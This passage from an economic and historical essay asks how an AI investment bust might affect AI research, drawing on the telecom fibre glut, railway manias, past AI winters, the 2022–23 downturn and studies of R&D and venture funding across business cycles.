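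Nearly all the excess capacity came from better equipment at the ends of the cables, which let each fibre carry more data. The amount of fibre grew fivefold while demand grew fourfold, so digging alone would have caused little of the glut. AI companies face a similar risk from better software. If a new method let each chip do 20 times as much work, data centres planned for the old method could turn out far too large, unless demand also grew 20-fold.

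Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, forecast traffic growth correctly but was still hurt by rivals that overestimated it. According to Odlyzko (2023), the company planned for traffic to double each year while the rest of the industry talked of tenfold growth. Competitors who believed the larger figure entered the market and built too, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002.

Equipment makers had added to the overbuilding by lending carriers the money to buy their products, a practice that *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* compares to the circular deals between AI companies. Lucent, then one of the largest equipment makers, lent heavily to a carrier called Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. When a borrower like Winstar fails, the supplier loses both its loan and a customer. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is safer for OpenAI than a loan would be, because OpenAI doesn't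 have to repay money it received for shares.

WorldCom, which owned UUNet, also filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after an accounting fraud came to light. It was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Several other cable companies failed, and those that survived lost at least 90% of their peak market value, according to Transformer.

### Users and researchers

People kept using the networks when the companies that owned them failed. In Odlyzko's account, total revenue from telecom services was still rising after the crash. Long-distance carriers were losing voice revenue, but their data business was growing and mobile phone companies were booming. He found a real crash only among equipment suppliers.

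New owners could buy networks out of bankruptcy for much less than they had cost to build, so they could charge customers less. Cheap long-distance bandwidth then helped make online video and cloud computing affordable later in the decade. Fibre from the boom years still works today, as Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* (2025) points out.

Cheap capacity alone did not create these uses, though. In December 1998 SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Odlyzko found that traffic spurted briefly, then went back to growing at about 88% a year, the average for the whole period he studied. Online video also needed fast connections into people's homes, and most of the surplus fibre ran between cities. Other companies took years to supply the other things these uses needed.

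How much each bust harmed research depended on whether it hit the companies doing that research. Most dot-coms applied existing web technology, so their closure did little harm to research. Google, which did advance the technology, kept growing. In 2003 and 2004 it published influential papers on storing and processing data across thousands of cheap computers. In telecoms, much of the research took place at the equipment makers, which suffered most. Lucent severely shrank its Bell Labs, where the transistor had been invented. AI is closer to the telecom case, because the labs that depend on outside investors also build some of the most capable models. A bust that hit only the startups using those models would be more like the dot-com case.

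### Railways and the 51 innovations

The split between investors' losses and users' gains was even sharper in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. Railway investment reached about 7% of national income in 1847, and nearly 55% of all investment in fixed assets, according to *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009). The companies underestimated the cost and construction time of their lines and expected revenue far too soon. Shareholders lost heavily, but Odlyzko told Transformer that hardly any of the finished lines fell out of use, because fares and freight covered the running costs, which was enough to keep the trains running even if the construction costs were never recovered.

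An idle data centre could likewise reopen if its revenue covered electricity, repairs and staff, regardless of what the chips had originally cost. But its owner would soon have to replace the chips at full price, a problem the railways didn't have.

A statistic often cited in discussions of AI suggests that such bubbles are normal. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* reports that 37 of 51 technological innovations in a study, which it does not name, led to bubbles. The figure matches *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu, Will Armstrong and Bart Devoldere, which found bubbles in 73%, or 37, of 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000.

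The original finding is narrower than it sounds when retold. The researchers looked for a rapid rise and fall in the share price of the company behind each innovation, so a case can count as a bubble without a wider crash or wave of bankruptcies. They also found that these companies' shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, and that the companies typically sold new shares while prices were high. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the publisher's announcement, concludes that innovating companies can benefit from bubbles.

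This gives some support to the view that booms help finance new technology. But the sample contains only innovations that turned out to be major, and investors don't yet know whether AI will be one of them. One company's share price is also weak evidence of how its competitors did, and someone who bought shares in ten carmakers in 1905 may well have lost money on nine of them.

### Installation, crash and deployment

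Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, has a general theory of why busts and prosperity follow each other. She counts five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting 50 to 60 years. In the first two or three decades, the installation period, investors pour money into the new technology, companies compete fiercely, and speculation builds until it ends in a crash. Canal mania ended this way in 1793, railway mania in 1847 and the boom of the 1920s in 1929. If governments regulate finance and adapt their institutions after the crash, a deployment period follows, in which producers take over from financiers in directing investment and the whole economy learns to use the technology.

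In this theory, bubbles help get large networks built. A railway or telephone network is worth little until it connects many places, and a careful investor would not pay for all of it before any part made money, but a speculator might. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* applies this argument to AI spending. The economist Randall Morck makes a related argument that manias may benefit an economy that usually invests too little in innovation, even though the individual investors lose money.

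AI's place in Perez's scheme is unclear. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as one development within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, and compares it to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. In 2009 she dated that revolution's crash to 2000 and 2007–08. If so, deployment should already be under way, and it doesn't require a separate AI crash. Yet The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) puts AI in the installation phase and quotes Perez as saying she has "not seen a golden age happening without a crash". Perez's *Articles and Blogs* lists a 2022 essay on why this installation period has lasted so long.

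Five cases are too few, and their dates too flexible, to predict whether or when AI will crash. Recovery times also varied. The Victorian boom came soon after the railway crash, but the prosperity that Perez associates with the car and oil came only after the Second World War, more than 15 years after the 1929 crash.

Perez rejects the comparison between AI data centres and railways, though her theory has been used to suggest that an AI crash would leave behind infrastructure for the next boom. Infrastructure in her sense widens markets, as railways, canals and the internet did by letting companies reach new customers. She told Transformer that AI data centres are production capacity, like "very expensive steel plants", and that their output is sold over an internet that already exists.

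The distinction matters because her case for bubbles depends on networks. Half a railway between two cities is almost useless, but half of the planned data centres would still provide half of the planned compute. So AI doesn't need a mania to get past some minimum size, and companies could build more slowly without wasting what they had already built. Transformer goes further than she does and concludes that the AI boom will leave no useful infrastructure for the next one. That conclusion is less well supported. A cheap steel plant is useful to everyone who buys steel, and cheap compute would similarly help the thousands of companies that already build products on AI models, even if it brought them no new customers.

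### Fibre compared with AI chips

At the end of 2001, the ratio of capacity to demand on American long-distance networks was about 125 times what it had been four years earlier. If demand had doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to catch up. The fibre could sit unused that long because the ducts around it last for decades. The ducts were also much of the original expense, so a carrier can replace the strands inside fairly cheaply.

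AI chips lose much of their value if they sit unused for years. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that an AI data centre lasts perhaps three to five years. *AI Bubble or Boom?* (Boultwood, 2025) assumes 2.5 years for a chip and notes that better ones appear every 10 to 12 months. These are rough estimates, and an outdated chip can still run models, though at a higher cost per answer than a new one. But on either estimate, most of the chips from an AI boom would be worn out or obsolete after seven years, while many would still be worth using after a two-year slump.

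Some of what the money buys would last longer than the chips. Boultwood puts chips at about 60% of the cost of a data centre, so a $10 billion site might contain $6 billion of chips and $4 billion of land, buildings, cooling, power connections and other equipment. Whoever took over the site after a long slump would get some of those other assets cheaply but would have to buy new chips.

Greenstein also doubts that anyone could find another use for these sites. AI chips are poor at most ordinary computing, and many data centres stand where land and power are cheap, far from the people they would serve. A reader replying to the article disputed the point about distance. A signal takes less than a tenth of a second to cross the United States and back, while one of the models behind ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer. A remote site would therefore do for most uses of a chatbot,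 which makes it easier to switch a data centre from training new models to running existing ones, though it wouldn't help an owner who wanted to leave AI altogether.

The most important difference in AI's favour is that its compute is in heavy use, whereas the carriers' fibre was mostly idle. The AI labs ran short of compute in spring 2026, while the shortage Level 3 predicted never came. This difference isn't conclusive, because investors pay for part of that use. OpenAI sells its services for less than it spends, and customers might want much less of them if prices covered the full cost. A crash would test this quickly, because the labs would have less investor money to keep prices down.

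How far a bust spreads depends largely on who pays for construction. British railway shareholders in the 1840s lost their own money, and the major banks came through unharmed. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, compares AI's interlocking investments with the American railroad boom of the 1860s and 1870s, which ended in the panic of 1873 and a worldwide depression. Both booms built railroads, so the technology can't explain why the American bust did more damage.

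When Transformer published its article, Greenstein could take some comfort from the big technology companies' huge cash reserves. That reassurance is weaker now that most of the biggest spenders have negative free cash flow. Their older businesses still make them much stronger than the telecom carriers were, but neoclouds resemble the carriers more closely.

AI spending is large relative to the economy, though not unprecedented. The five biggest spenders' planned capex for 2026, at most $828 billion, is between 2% and 3% of American output (some of the money goes abroad). Britain spent 7% of its national income on railways in 1847, while venture funds in the dot-com boom grew to at most 1% of American output. Building data centres also requires much more construction work and equipment than the dot-coms did, so a sudden stop would take orders and jobs from many companies outside the AI industry.

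## What happened to AI research in earlier funding contractions?

Lucent had to shrink Bell Labs because it was losing money. Other backers, mainly governments, funded most AI research before about 2010, and they could stop paying even when the economy was doing well. Histories of the field usually date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 into the 1990s. AI research kept advancing through the recession of 2008–09 and the technology downturn of 2022–23, neither of which began with doubts about AI.

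### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. The council wanted help deciding which projects to support, according to *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a reply to Lighthill by McCarthy, one of the field's founders. Lighthill had no background in AI and described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but not of the ambitious work meant to unite them, and he was especially harsh about robotics. After the report came out in 1973, the British government ended its support for AI at most universities.

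The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about the military's influence over universities and barred the Defense Department from funding basic research that had no direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates this restriction to 1969, while Haigh dates the law that applied to ARPA to 1973. Either way, the cause was political and had little to do with the economy. Lighthill had also finished his report more than a year before a deep recession began in November 1973.

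Accounts differ on how much funding American AI researchers lost. According to Technology's Stories, ARPA began to cut AI funding in the early 1970s because the field's pioneers had not kept their promises. But the National Research Council found that ARPA's funding for the three leading universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford) "did not cease or even diminish much", although the agency demanded more reports and more practical results. Both accounts could be right, because ARPA cut particular projects. For example, it moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which was separate from the university and had committed heavily to robots.

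Speech recognition also lost funding. ARPA had spent $3 million a year on it for five years from 1971. One system, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. Some ARPA managers considered the programme a failure, and the agency dropped its plan to continue it for another five years.

IBM continued its speech research, partly because it hoped to sell more mainframe computers. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, James and Janet Baker, joined IBM in 1975 and left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. The Bakers then started their own company, Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a program that could transcribe continuous speech on a personal computer. A profitable parent company could sustain research after the government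 stopped paying, as IBM did, but it could also lose interest, as happened at Exxon, which lacked IBM's reason to want speech recognition.

Haigh goes further and doubts that the 1970s were a winter at all. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. Membership is a better measure of interest in AI than of funding, and a field can attract people while its best laboratories struggle, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse. The American military had not given up on AI either. According to War on the Rocks, a panel that advised the Defense Department in 1981 ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s.

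### The expert-systems bust

Much more money arrived in the 1980s, mostly for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules engineers wrote after interviewing experts. The best known, XCON, worked out which parts to supply with each order at the computer maker DEC, which said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives estimates of around $1 billion for investment in expert systems in 1985. US government spending on AI research also rose, from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987.

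The programs turned out to be expensive to maintain and unreliable outside their narrow subjects. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, compares the expert-systems companies with those selling relational databases, the kind most businesses now use. Both groups grew out of university research and sold software to the same sort of customer at about the same time, but the database companies, including Oracle, thrived. A general shortage of money would probably have hurt both groups, so the comparison suggests that the expert-systems companies did badly mainly because their products were weak.

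Hardware makers failed for a different technical reason. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold costly computers designed to run it. General-purpose workstations from Sun and others soon ran the same programs for much less. Lisp Machines, another specialist maker, went bankrupt in 1987. Investors in specialized AI hardware therefore lost their money even where customers still wanted the software.

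Many of the software companies survived longer. Senator lists four of the most prominent, which sold consulting and expert-system "shells", programs with the reasoning part built in but no rules. Customers found that writing the rules was the main expense, so an empty shell was not worth much. The four companies stopped being important long before they closed, but two stayed independent until other companies bought them in 1998 and 1999, and the other two lasted into the 2000s.

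Government funding fell later than private funding. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its flagship project to build a self-driving vehicle for the army. Total federal spending on AI research still rose to $274 million in 1988, but DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million, so long-term work was cut first. The agency then shifted its attention from AI to high-performance computing. Doubts about AI and budget cuts under President Reagan both contributed to the retreat.

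The wider economy doesn't explain the bust. Despite the stock market crash of October 1987, the American economy kept growing until July 1990, and the market for Lisp machines had collapsed by then. South Korea's AI funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, which suggests that the winter was not worldwide. In the United States, however, it lasted a long time. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students, and that attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

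### Neural networks on small budgets

The research that led to today's AI had little funding to lose in this bust, because hardly any of the boom's money had gone to it. That research was on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. The leading AI laboratories had largely abandoned neural networks by the 1970s, and the main AI textbooks of the 1980s dismissed them or left them out. In 1986, when the expert-systems boom was near its height, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on how to train networks with several layers.

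Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. He had support from Canada's science and engineering research council and from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). He left the United States partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. Bell Labs, which the telephone company AT&T then owned, funded separate research on networks that learned to read handwritten digits. By 1996 these networks were in commercial machines for reading cheques.

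In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural networks, led by Hinton. Its first summer school, a year later, had 28 participants. A group that small could survive on grants that were tiny compared with a large laboratory's budget.

Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in expert systems made room for other approaches, but this does not show that scarcity was good for AI. People remember neural networks because they eventually worked. Artificial life, the attempt to simulate evolution and other living processes on computers, also became fashionable in the 1990s and then faded as a field. Neural networks needed more computing power and data than anyone had in 1990, so a large grant might not have helped them much then. By 2005 it might have helped a good deal, and nobody can say how long the shortage of money delayed progress.

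### The recession of 2008 and 2009

The recession that began in December 2007 was the worst in the United States since the 1930s. American venture investment fell by more than a third in 2009, and Nvidia's share price dropped by more than 80% between late 2007 and late 2008. Yet deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, advanced quickly in these years. CIFAR renewed its programme in 2008, according to its *Learning in Machines & Brains*. In 2009 researchers led by Fei-Fei Li published ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs for training and testing programs.

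That summer Hinton took neural networks to Microsoft, which had announced its first large layoffs in January. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a speech-recognition system that a large company had been developing for over a decade, according to Communications of the ACM. Three years later Hinton and two other students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily won a competition based on ImageNet with a network called AlexNet. They had trained it in less than a week on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

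AI research is much more likely to have continued through the recession because it was cheap than because it was independent of the business cycle. A professor and two students cost Microsoft almost nothing, and almost any research grant could have paid for two graphics cards. The expensive part was designing and manufacturing those cards, and people who played video games had already paid for that. If AlexNet had needed $100 million of hardware in 2009, Hinton would have had to find a company or an investor willing to spend that much during a financial crisis.

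The recession may still have harmed AI research. Some students may have left for safer jobs, and some companies may have turned down projects like Hinton's. Those losses would be invisible now, but without them AlexNet might have appeared in 2011 rather than 2012.

### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

By 2022 the frontier labs needed large amounts of outside funding, so the downturn that began that year is a better guide to the present. It started when inflation led the Federal Reserve to raise its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Investors could now earn a good return on safe bonds, so they became less willing to pay for companies that might make a profit in ten years. The United States had a bear market but no recession.

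Nvidia's shares lost about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, but the fall was a poor measure of demand for AI. Sales of its graphics cards for video games slumped, while its data-centre business, which included AI chips, grew by about 40% in the financial year to January 2023.

Large technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut tens of thousands of jobs, including some in teams that worked on AI ethics and safety. Meta announced 21,000 cuts in two rounds, and Amazon announced 27,000. On 18 January 2023 Microsoft said that it would cut 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that the company would keep investing in strategic areas. Five days later Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion.

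The table compares funding for startups and labs, using figures the data company Crunchbase published in January 2024. The last two rows come from subtracting the rows above them.

| Venture investment worldwide | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | $462 billion | $285 billion | −38% |
| All AI companies, including labs | $45.8 billion | about $50 billion | +9% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection | about $0.8 billion | about $18 billion | more than 20-fold |
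| All other AI companies | about $45 billion | about $32 billion | about −29% |
| Companies outside AI | about $416 billion | about $235 billion | about −44% |

Inflection was a new lab that raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, with Microsoft and Nvidia among its investors. Apart from these three labs, AI companies did better than other startups but still lost more than a quarter of their funding. Total AI funding rose only because a few labs raised so much. Venture funds had raised plenty of money in 2022 but chose not to spend it, and the boom in one small group of companies did little to persuade them to invest in the rest.

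The labs' total is also larger than the cash they received that year. Microsoft paid OpenAI in instalments, a good part of it in cloud credits. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. It raised another $450 million in May 2023. Amazon then promised it up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion, but together they paid only $1.75 billion at first.

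ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, complicates the comparison. It persuaded many investors that AI was about to become a huge business, and few downturns will include an event like that. OpenAI was reportedly negotiating with Microsoft before the release, so Microsoft might have invested anyway. But Anthropic and Inflection would very likely have raised less in 2023 if the public had not yet used a chatbot that worked well.

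Some AI projects were cut even though a large company owned or backed them. Alphabet closed DeepMind's office in Edmonton, Canada, as part of its cuts in January 2023. Argo AI, a self-driving-car company with about 2,000 employees, shut down in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen decided to stop funding it. Ford no longer expected to make money from fully self-driving cars soon. Like Exxon with speech recognition, the carmakers had other businesses and could do without this one.

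Training compute kept growing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, in the middle of the bear market. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. This is limited evidence that training compute can keep growing through a downturn, because companies plan and pay for large computers well before they use them, and investors had committed the money for GPT-4 before interest rates rose.

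Models that companies planned during the downturn are a better test. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 20 times as much training compute as GPT-4. There is no obvious period when a shortage of money held back the largest models, though compute estimates could be off by a factor of two or more for models whose makers don't publish the details.

### The cost of a model and who pays

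Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, about 100,000 times the price of the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet ten years earlier. (The comparison is rough, since AlexNet's team kept the cards and paid nobody to use them.) Costs have risen enormously again since 2023, and the sources of funding have changed with them. Governments, CIFAR and a few companies with old, profitable businesses paid for neural network research until about 2012. Technology companies then took over most of the cost, and today the investor-financed labs also rely on shareholders and lenders worldwide.

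In 2023 large companies could find money for AI by spending less on other things. Amazon cut its capital spending from about $64 billion to about $53 billion that year, mainly by building fewer warehouses, and Meta cut its own from about $32 billion to $28 billion while redesigning some data centres for AI. Shifting money this way would be much harder now, because AI data centres and chips take up most of the capital budget. A company that had to reduce its capital spending by a quarter in 2027 could hardly avoid cutting its AI spending.

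It has also become harder for one backer to rescue a lab. Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI, paid over time, was about 11% of the cash Microsoft's business produced in the year to June 2023. On OpenAI's own forecast, it needs an average of about $56 billion a year from outsiders until 2030. That is about 30% of the cash Microsoft's business produced in its latest financial year, before any spending on its own data centres.

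A fall in orders is less likely to bankrupt hardware makers now than it was in the 1980s. The specialist Lisp-machine makers were small companies, although Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold such computers. All of them produced few machines, mainly for research laboratories, and cheaper mass-market computers overtook them. AI chips now come from some of the richest companies in the world, as Senator points out. But AI research survived the 1980s bust because it was cheap, and the labs of 2023 survived because investors still believed in AI. No earlier contraction shows what happens when research costs tens of billions of dollars a year and the people paying for it lose faith in it.

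## Who cuts research when money is short?

No earlier AI bust hit research on today's scale, but economists have used records from thousands of companies to study ordinary research and development (R&D) through many recessions. Their studies are a better guide to which companies cut research than to how much a frontier lab would cut, because ordinary R&D money goes mostly to people, while a lab's goes mostly to compute.

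### Why research should rise in a recession

In theory, companies should do more research when business is bad. An engineer developing next year's product can't also help make this year's. If the company has plenty of orders, it loses sales by moving her to research, but if half the factory is idle it loses very little. The same reasoning applies between companies, since people laid off by one can join a startup with a new idea.

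Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending*, supports the argument with two pieces of evidence. About 40% of the wages in American R&D go to support staff, many of whom could presumably do other work. Researchers also seem to be as productive in recessions as in booms, judging by the number of patents a given amount of research yields.

Private R&D in the United States is nevertheless procyclical, meaning that its growth tends to rise in booms and fall in downturns. Barlevy, an economist at the Chicago Fed, compared economic growth from 1954 to 2002 with two measures of private R&D: inflation-adjusted spending and the number of scientists and engineers. Growth in at least one of them fell in almost every recession year, with the early 1980s as the exception. Research may still have grown in those years, but more slowly.

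Slowdowns in R&D do not always coincide with recessions, however. Growth in R&D spending began to decline only after the recession of 1990–91 had ended. Spending fell sharply in the recession of 2001, but growth in the number of researchers had started to slow several years earlier.

National totals are also a poor guide to what startups do. Companies with at least 5,000 employees carried out 81% of privately financed R&D between 1957 and 1998, so small companies could have halved their research without much effect on the total.

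### Profits that don't last

Barlevy argues that a company profits from an idea only until rivals learn from it and improve on it. A company that expects to lose its lead within a few years therefore cares a lot about business conditions in those years, and they are better in a boom.

Research in a recession pays better than research in a boom only if the inventor's lead lasts. The numbers in this example are invented and ignore interest. Suppose an invention earns $10 million in a normal year and $4 million in a recession year. The research behind it costs $20 million normally but $16 million in a recession, when staff are easier to spare. If a rival takes over the market after three years, an invention launched at the start of a two-year recession earns $18 million, or $1.13 per dollar of research, while one launched in a boom earns $1.50 per dollar. If the inventor keeps the market for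 ten years, the recession launch earns $5.50 per dollar and the boom launch earns $5.00.

Barlevy argues that companies can't easily do research in a recession and hide the result until the recovery, because they usually patent an idea soon after they have it, and a patent shows rivals how the idea works. AI labs depend less on patents and could more easily hold back a finished model, but its lead would shrink while they waited.

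Barlevy (2004) models this mathematically in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*. In the simplest version, research still rises in recessions because profits fluctuate no more than the rest of the economy. Research falls only when he adds fixed costs, which companies have to pay however little they sell and which make profits swing much more widely. This is reasonable, since real profits do swing widely, but it means that short-lived leads alone don't explain why research falls in recessions.

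His best evidence comes from companies that had little need to borrow. He looked at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash, and at those with a net worth of at least $150 million, both in 1996 dollars. Their research followed the economy even more closely than other companies' did. It slowed in both recessions of the early 1980s, when total R&D kept growing at its earlier rate. If a shortage of money were the whole explanation, these companies should have done more research in recessions.

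Barlevy also points out that companies tend to retrain workers, reorganise and upgrade machinery when demand is weak. These can cost as much as research, so a general shortage of credit should have reduced them too. The difference is that rivals can learn from a company's research but learn little from its training courses.

Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) found more support for this theory in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*. R&D was more procyclical in industries where products became obsolete quickly and patents gave weak protection. Frontier AI fits that description because rivals often match a leading model within months.

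Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, concludes that research probably rises and falls with the economy more than is good for society, though he allows that there may be good reasons for some of this. If he is right, cheap loans in a recession would do little to keep large companies' research going, because they don't cut it for lack of money.

### Companies that can't borrow

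French data support the rival explanation, that companies would like to do research in recessions but can't pay for it. Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012) analysed 13,000 companies from 1994 to 2004 in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment evidence from France*. R&D at companies without credit problems rose when business was bad, as the original theory predicts. The tighter a company's credit, the more closely its R&D followed the business cycle, and at the more constrained companies it fell sharply in recessions.

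The effect appeared only in industries that relied heavily on outside finance or had few tangible assets. A lender can seize a building if a borrower fails, but half-finished research is hard to sell. An investor-financed lab meets both conditions, since it depends on outside money and rents most of its data centres.

The researchers identified constrained companies mainly by missed payments to suppliers. This measure is sensible but imperfect, because a company that can't pay its suppliers may be failing for other reasons, and a failing company would cut research even if a bank offered it a loan. France also had no deep recession in those years, so the study is more informative about ordinary downturns than about a crash.

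In the French results, R&D at companies with plenty of money rose in bad times, while in the American results it fell. Part of the reason may be that a company having a bad year on its own, unlike one in a national recession, can expect customers to be there when its new product is ready. The companies Barlevy studied were also listed and mostly large, and he compared averages for whole groups, so he couldn't separate the effect of cash from everything else that large companies have in common.

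*On the Cyclicality of R&D* (Ouyang, 2007) also considers shortages of cash, along with a third possibility, that improving technology causes the pattern. A breakthrough can raise sales and make further research more attractive at the same time. When the breakthroughs run out, sales and research both weaken, although neither caused the other to. A shortage of money would then seem to have hurt research more than it did, and the same would be true after a technical disappointment in AI.

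The two main explanations can apply to different companies. Alphabet might slow its AI research in a recession because new products would earn less, even though it could afford to continue. OpenAI might want to continue but lack the money.

### The share boom of the 1990s

Young technology companies depend especially on selling shares because they usually make little or no profit, banks rarely lend to them, and venture capital typically supports a company for only three or four years. A stock-market listing lets them raise far more. Young companies in one sample that became leaders in their industries had raised an average of about $20 million from venture funds and more than $1 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Brown and Petersen's *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (2007).

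One study compared companies that had listed since 1970 with established ones in six American manufacturing industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components. It estimated how each group's R&D responded to sales of new shares, after allowing for changes in demand. It found a large response among the newer companies and none among the established ones.

The Nasdaq bubble tested these estimates, and Brown and Petersen found the pattern the estimates implied. Research at the newer companies rose and then fell with the supply of share capital around 2000, while the established companies carried on much as before.

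Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, added companies' own cash flow to the analysis. Cash flow and new shares both affected R&D at young high-tech companies, but neither had a significant effect at mature ones. The effects on young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American R&D boom of the 1990s. This is consistent with the 81% figure for large companies, because young companies can do a minority of the research and still account for most of the change in it.

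It is hard in these studies to separate the effect of having money from the effect of having good research opportunities. A company with a promising new drug can sell more shares and also has more reason to do research. Controls for demand help, but they can't account for everything investors knew about a company's prospects. The contrast between young and mature companies is more convincing, because both groups faced the same technology and the same crash. Even so, young companies may have had more of the ideas that looked promising in 1999 but no longer did in 2001.

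The newly listed Anthropic looks like one of the newer companies in this research, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an established one. If so, a fall in share prices should hurt Anthropic's research budget much more than Google DeepMind's. But the difference between new and established companies is probably smaller than it was in the 1990s, because Alphabet now spends more than it earns.

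Selling stock also helped newcomers overtake established companies. In five of the six industries, the companies that dominated in 1970 lost most of their share of sales and research, nearly all of it to companies that went public in the 1980s and 1990s. A long shortage of equity funding would probably have slowed this change.

### Hot and cold markets for startups

Venture investors respond strongly to the stock market even though they buy shares in private companies. *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2008) examined American venture investments from 1975 to 1998. When the stock market became more favourable to an industry, the investors with the most experience in that industry increased their spending most. Their extra investments did about as well as their usual ones.

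This counts against the idea that venture booms come mainly from ignorant newcomers copying each other, the pattern Goldfarb and colleagues suggested for the dot-coms, though the data stop before the worst of that bubble. It also suggests that the most knowledgeable AI investors might pull back fastest if AI shares kept falling, although the study looked mainly at expansion.

The type of startup that gets funded also changes. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They measured how "hot" the market was by how many other startups received first funding in the same quarter.

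Startups funded in hot markets failed more often. The chance of bankruptcy was 20% for a startup funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) and 35% for one funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile). But those that went public were worth more at listing. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile added $54 million to a company's value at that point, when the median was $151 million. Companies from hot markets also filed more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. The results for bankruptcy and value held when the researchers left out the most extreme quarters of the internet bubble.

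The combination of more failures and bigger successes in booms suggests that investors were taking greater risks. If they had only become careless, the successes should have been smaller too. Investors can tell an unusual startup from a safe one, though they often can't tell at the start whether it is good. A partner at the venture firm Bessemer declined to meet Google's founders because he saw no need for another search engine. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and its stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005.

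Such risks are more attractive when money is abundant because an experimental startup will need to raise more later. In another invented example, an investor can pay $10 million for a one-in-ten chance of a stake worth $150 million, as long as somebody else funds the next round. If a startup with good results can be sure of that round, the chance is worth $15 million. If only half of such startups will find the money, it is worth $7.5 million, and the investor should refuse. A startup that can soon cover its costs from revenue avoids most of this danger, so it looks better to investors when money is short, even if it is much less ambitious.

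Exciting but risky new technologies might also cause hot markets, which would produce the same pattern without money changing anyone's behaviour. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and endowments tend to set one budget for all private investments, so a good year for buyout funds also brings more money into venture capital. That extra money has little to do with what startups are inventing, but it was associated with an even stronger shift towards risky startups.

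The test depends on the assumption that whatever made buyout funds popular didn't also change investors' taste for risk two years later. Low interest rates could conceivably have done both. But the researchers also found that individual firms, especially the experienced ones, took more risk in hot markets than at other times.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that startups funded in cold markets were less likely to go bankrupt and more likely to list on the stock market, but also less likely to become enormous successes. An AI startup that sells bookkeeping software might therefore get through a funding contraction quite easily, while one that wanted three years to try an alternative to today's neural networks would struggle. The lower bankruptcy rate and higher listing rate fit the view that scarcity is healthy, for which people sometimes cite the many large companies founded in recessions.

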